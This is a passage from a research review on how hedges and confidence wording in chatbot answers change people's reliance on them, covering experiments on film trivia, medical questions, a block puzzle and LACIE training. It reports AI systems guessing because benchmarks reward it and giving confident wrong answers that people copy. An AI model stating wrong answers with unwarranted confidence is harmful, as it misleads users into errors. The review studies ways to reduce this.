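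Two other explanations for overconfidence don't depend on a dislike of hedges. Sadi and colleagues point to tests that give credit only for right answers. A guess sometimes earns a point on these tests but "I don't know" never does, so a developer who optimises for the score will produce a model that guesses. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it, much as people convince themselves that a choice they have made was right. They also note that people tend to prefer detailed explanations, so RLHF may favour longer answers too.

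### When people could have said "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues studied the effects of wrong AI advice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The paper found all three changes, but in different experiments.

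The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered the six film questions and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model that the researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically. The results without any payment for accuracy were:

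| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Right answers, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | 36% → 6% | Not reported |
| 1b (recorded answers) | 44% → 3% | Not reported |
| 2 (people also rated their confidence) | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 3 | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |

Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% in the pooled results of experiments 2 to 4. The rise in confidence comes from experiment 2, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Participants in that experiment may have guessed more because they had to rate their confidence after each question.

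The drop in accuracy alone understates the harm. In experiment 3, for every 100 questions, people without AI answered about 28 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and said "I don't know" to 32. With AI, they answered about 11 correctly and 87 incorrectly, and said "I don't know" to 2. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, about 30 replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer. Most of the experiments described earlier required an answer to every question, so they couldn't measure how often a wrong answer replaced an "I don't know", which was the larger effect here.

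People's confidence also stopped matching their accuracy when they used AI. In experiment 2, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time. People with AI rated theirs at 76 and were right 10% of the time.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When people with AI earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the model less often and got 14% to 17% of questions right, compared with 7% to 11% without the incentive. They still said "I don't know" at most 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for people who had the same incentive but no AI.

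The scoring may slightly exaggerate the loss of right answers. For the question about Monica's vehicle, the researchers accepted "a car" as correct, and one of the model's answers was a 2007 Fiat 500. Someone who would have written "a car" but copied "a Fiat 500" would presumably be marked wrong only because the answer was more specific. This affects one question in six, so it can't account for the fall in "I don't know" answers.

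#### Wrong advice or confident wording?

Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had access to AI with people who didn't. Their experiments show that wrong advice does harm, but they can't isolate the harm of confident wording because they didn't compare a firm version of an answer with a hedged one.

The Fiat answer was a plain statement with no marker of certainty and some fluent, invented detail about how the car suited Monica's practical character. People might have followed it because it had no hedge, because of the detail, or because any answer seemed better than none. The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one, or stopped thinking sooner because the text was fluent.

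*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations didn't help them significantly more than no explanation. Because the trial compared correct and misleading explanations, it also tested the content of the advice, not how sure it sounded.

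A version of the film experiment could separate the possibilities by giving people the same wrong answer as a plain statement, with "I'm certain", with a hedge, or with a paragraph of explanation. If people stopped answering "I don't know" even when the advice was hedged, better wording alone wouldn't bring those answers back.

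## Hedges placed on right and wrong answers

A chatbot that hedged its doubtful answers would give people some warning of its mistakes. But people also reject right answers that sound unsure, so the effect of hedging depends largely on which answers are hedged. *Selective hedging* puts hedges mostly on wrong answers, while *blanket hedging* puts them on right and wrong answers alike. Selective hedging can help people tell good advice from bad, but blanket hedging may only make them reject more of both.

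### Random hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges that were unrelated to whether an answer was right. Each of their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional search engine. Its answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were right. Participants could also follow the links in each answer or search the web.

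One group saw only plain answers. For two other groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers. The hedges were in the first person for one of these groups ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). A fourth group had no AI.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
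| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Right final answers | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

(The group without AI never saw its answers, so 58% is how often they reached the same answer independently.)

First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the AI and less confident in its answers, and raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these could be due to chance. People without AI did about as well as anyone, because this AI was wrong half the time. The first-person hedges therefore mostly undid the harm caused by unhedged answers.

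Poelitz and colleagues summarise this experiment as finding that hedges didn't improve accuracy, but that is true only when answers with and without a hedge are compared within each group. In the first-person group, people were right on 76% of the questions with hedged answers and 74% of the others, which isn't a significant difference.

The overall figures also hide opposite effects on right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues separated the two in an exploratory analysis:

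| | Right final answers when the AI was right | Right final answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| Plain-answer group | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

(These are estimates from statistical models, so they don't average exactly to the overall figures.)

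Because the questions were yes-or-no, anyone who rejected a wrong AI answer ended up with the right one. A first-person hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points and of right answers by 3. An impersonal hedge reduced acceptance by 15 and 12 points, respectively. Neither kind eliminated overreliance. Even when a wrong answer began with "I'm not sure", about half of people's final answers agreed with it.

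### Why a random hedge could help

A random hedge contains no information about whether the answer is right, but it can still improve decisions if it prompts people to check. People in this experiment could search the web, and they reported doing so for 34% of questions when the answer had a first-person hedge, compared with 23% otherwise. They also said they relied on the AI's answer less often (57% compared with 73%). People without AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, were right about three quarters of the time, so checking often led people to the right answer even when a hedge had made them doubt it.

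Seeing some hedges may also have made people more careful with answers that had none. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that saw only plain answers. But the evidence is weak, because the impersonal group showed no such difference and these estimates come from separate statistical models.

Frequent first-person hedging made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 with plain answers), an effect that accuracy doesn't measure. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". Impersonal hedges didn't have this effect. Participants who saw them were less likely to blame the AI's limitations for the uncertainty and more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question.

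### A puzzle in which hedges fell on wrong moves

Poelitz and colleagues compared hedges placed only on wrong answers with hedges that followed a model's own uncertainty. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person sees a pattern of four blocks and an AI holds 24 similar-looking pieces. The person describes a piece, and the AI places one and replies. The person usually can't see which piece the AI placed.

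The 210 participants took the place of the person giving instructions. They read a recorded conversation up to one of the AI's replies, then rated how likely the AI was to have placed the intended piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose to accept the move, have it undone, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and only 36% of its moves in these conversations were right.

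Each participant saw one of five versions. The first used the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the person's vague description. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. The third also added a hedge to about half of the wrong moves, chosen by researchers who knew which moves were wrong. The fourth placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty. The fifth used the original messages but showed participants the board.

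| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0 to 100) | Right decisions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79% | 78% | 86 | 43% |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 86 | 56% |
| Description and researchers' hedges | 74% | 36% | 59 | 67% |
| Description and model's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 57 | 54% |
| Original messages and the board | 65% | 30% | 83 | 68% |

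The last column is a calculation from the reported averages. It counts a decision as right if the participant accepted a right move or did anything other than accept a wrong one:

$$0.364 \times \text{right moves accepted} + 0.636 \times \text{wrong moves not accepted}$$

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description of the move cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without reducing acceptance of right ones, even though the AI sounded equally confident. People could compare the description with the instruction and notice, for example, that the AI had placed a piece with the wrong pattern. The AI only had to state what it had done, and didn't have to detect that it might be wrong.

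Well-placed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points and acceptance of right moves by 5. People who saw these hedges did about as well as people who could see the board. The evidence for this extra benefit is weaker than the evidence for the description, because the 21-point drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The share of right decisions can mislead because most moves were wrong. Someone who rejected every move would have been right 64% of the time, more often than people who saw the description alone and nearly as often as those who saw well-placed hedges, but would never have finished a puzzle. How much more often people accepted right moves than wrong ones shows more directly whether they could tell them apart. The difference was 22 percentage points with the description alone, 37 with the researchers' hedges and 10 with the model's own hedges.

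### The cost of hedging a right answer

Poelitz and colleagues also compared how often people accepted the same moves with and without hedges in the conversation:

| Who placed the hedges | Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted in the group with hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Wrong, with a hedge | 59% | 34% |
| Researchers | Wrong, without a hedge | 51% | 37% |
| Researchers | Right, without a hedge | 79% | 74% |
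| Model | Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Model | Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Model | Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Model | Right, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

When the model hedged a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. People could usually recognise these moves as right from the description, but the hedge led many to reject them. When it hedged a wrong move, acceptance fell less, from 57% to 41%, and that drop could be due to chance.

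The drop from 87% to 49% is based on only 13 right moves, and the researchers didn't test it for significance. But it fits the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, where people rejected far more right answers when the AI labelled them low confidence.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges based on the model's own uncertainty can do more harm than good. Their results clearly show that these hedges were worse than the researchers' hedges, but not that they were worse than no hedges. The group that saw the hedges based on the model's uncertainty made right decisions about as often as the group with the description alone (54% versus 56%), and the two groups didn't differ significantly in their ability to tell right moves from wrong ones.

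Participants also judged recorded moves, so their choices had no consequences. In a live game, someone who asked for an explanation would get one, and might then accept a correct move they had doubted. The researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed the hedges, so their hedges are a best case that no real system could match.

#### Why the model's hedges missed

To decide when to hedge, the researchers asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They then computed the *entropy* of its answer, which is higher when the probability is spread over more pieces:

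$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24} p_i \ln p_i$$

The AI's message included a hedge if $H$ was above 1.34. An even split between four pieces ($H = 1.39$) would trigger a hedge, but an even split between three ($H = 1.10$) wouldn't.

This rule hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, the rule did little better than hedging at random. On these moves, the probability the model gave to the piece it had placed separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5).

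Similar-looking pieces are one cause. When the researchers added more of them to the board, the models made many more errors, but their reported uncertainty rose only slightly. A model often moved most of its probability to one wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. The newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. A rule that hedged the more uncertain half of each model's moves would have hedged 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

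A model can ask a question instead of hedging. When given pictures of the pieces, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 17% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6% and GPT-4.1 on 3%. GPT-5 asked about 22% of the instructions that had led to a wrong move in the recorded game and 11% of those that had led to a right one. When given written descriptions of the pieces instead, GPT-5 no longer asked significantly more often about the instructions that had led to wrong moves.

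### How accurate can an AI be before hedging does harm?

The two experiments used AIs that were right 50% and 36% of the time, which makes hedging look better than it would with a more accurate AI. Suppose hedges reduce acceptance of wrong answers by $w$ percentage points and of right answers by $r$, and the AI is right with probability $p$. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a right decision, the change in the share of right decisions is

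$$(1-p)\,w - p\,r$$

This is positive as long as $p$ is below $w/(w+r)$. Applying the formula to the reported averages gives a rough limit for each kind of hedge:

| Hedges | Fall in acceptance of wrong answers, w | Fall in acceptance of right answers, r | Hedges help if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: random, first person | 8 points | 3 points | 74% of the time |
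| Kim and colleagues: random, impersonal | 15 points | 12 points | 57% of the time |
| Poelitz and colleagues: on wrong moves only | 21 points | 5 points | 81% of the time |
| Poelitz and colleagues: model's own | 7 points | 19 points | 27% of the time |

The limits assume that people would respond in the same way to hedges from a more accurate AI, and some are based on small, uncertain differences. But the limits show why hedges may help people who use a poor AI and hurt those who use a good one. They also help explain why random hedges worked better on the medical questions, where people could look up a doubtful answer, than nearly random hedges did in the puzzle, where they had nothing more to check.

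The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, $w$ counts ten times as much, and even the model's own hedges would be worthwhile as long as the AI was right less than 79% of the time. A pharmacist might accept that trade, but someone who wants quick answers to trivia questions probably wouldn't.

### Does moderate hedging beat heavy hedging?

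Steyvers and colleagues found that stronger hedges make people less confident in an answer, but this doesn't show which strength of hedge leads to the best decisions.

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 participants played the word-guessing game Codenames with AI advice that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Participants whose advice expressed medium uncertainty trusted the AI more, were more satisfied and performed better than those whose advice expressed low or high uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the AI was.

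The last part is surprising because, if hedges only changed how often people followed the advice, an accurate AI should help most when it sounds sure, and an inaccurate one when it sounds very unsure. Perhaps a moderate hedge makes people think about the advice, whereas they copy advice that sounds certain and ignore advice that sounds very doubtful. A summary of the project gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much moderate hedging helped. One word game is not enough evidence to recommend moderate hedging for every kind of advice. Xu and colleagues put accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

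Mild hedges may also go unnoticed. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people rated 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. About half the replies used tentative wording, but participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way. By contrast, the more explicit hedges in Poelitz and colleagues' study lowered the AI's apparent confidence by 27 points out of 100.

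Some of the medical replies also had a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the advice doesn't replace a professional opinion. A standing disclaimer is an extreme form of blanket hedging because it appears whether the advice is right or wrong. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The evidence is weak because the study didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, everyone saw the replies in the same order, and people reported only what they would do.

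#### Showing which part is uncertain

When only one part of an answer is doubtful, a hedge on the whole answer doesn't show which part. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more specific signals on 192 people, using medical questions modelled on those of Kim and colleagues. The AI was again right on half of them. Participants saw either no uncertainty signal, a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, or red highlights on uncertain words. The uncertainty figures came from the model itself, GPT-4o-mini.

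None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. The word highlights made people agree with the AI *more*, perhaps because they assumed the unhighlighted words were reliable. First-person hedges made people check other sources more in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the diagram made them check less, and they seem to have used it as a substitute for checking. The questions were very hard, which may have hidden some benefit, and the model's reported confidence was often high for wrong answers.

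Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not add much either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment with about 200 people. Those who got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty were no more or less confident in their decisions than those who got none, and they reported relying on the AI about as much.

### Training a model to hedge its mistakes

Sadi and colleagues found that chatbots don't hedge most of their errors. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made an early attempt to train a model to do better. Their method, *LACIE* (listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence), is based on a game between two models.

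One model, the speaker, answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each answer. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text, so that the listener had to go by how the speaker sounded. They then ranked the outcomes:

1. a right answer that the listener accepted, or a wrong one that it rejected (equally good)
2. a right answer that the listener rejected
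3. a wrong answer that the listener accepted

They built about 14,000 pairs of answers from these rankings and trained the speaker to produce answers more like the better one in each pair. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary training on human preferences can discourage hedges, but training on these pairs rewards a hedge when the answer is wrong. They also chose to rank a confidently wrong answer below a hesitant correct one, which may not suit every use.

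The researchers tested the method on people with Mistral-7B, a small open model. Five annotators accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions from the model before and after training. Leaving out questions whose answers the annotators already knew, the reported counts work out as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
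| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

Acceptance of wrong answers fell by almost half, while acceptance of right answers hardly changed. The model gave 37 right answers both times, so people did better because of how it presented its answers. Selective hedging is supposed to produce this result, and the model did it without a researcher telling it which test answers were wrong.

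Hedges probably explain only part of the improvement. In a larger automated test, the trained model declined to answer about a quarter of the questions, compared with 1% before training, and people would naturally reject an answer such as "I don't know". The model also sounded surer when it was right. When asked the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the right month with 100% confidence and added "Duh". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might not enjoy working with such a model. The human evaluation had only five annotators and used a model that is now old, so it shows that the approach can work but not how well it would work in a current chatbot.

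Training a model on whether its answers were right, without a listener, helped less than LACIE. For the same model, the AUROC of the listener's acceptance, which measures how well acceptance separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.54 to 0.58 with correctness training and to 0.74 with LACIE. A model apparently needs to learn how listeners interpret its wording as well as when it is likely to be wrong.

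Researchers have since tried other ways to match hedges to a model's confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains models further and has improved the calibration of their hedges. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rewrite an answer with hedges that fit a target level of confidence, without changing the answer's meaning. If the target is high for a wrong answer, the rewritten answer will still sound sure.

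The same expression of uncertainty can also reflect different levels of confidence in models and people. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 such expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They found that models often use a word like "possible" when they are much less uncertain than a person would be. Their method, VOCAL, uses a model's right and wrong answers to estimate what probability each of its expressions should stand for. This helps software estimate whether an answer is right, but users will still read "possible" in its ordinary sense unless the chatbot also changes the word.
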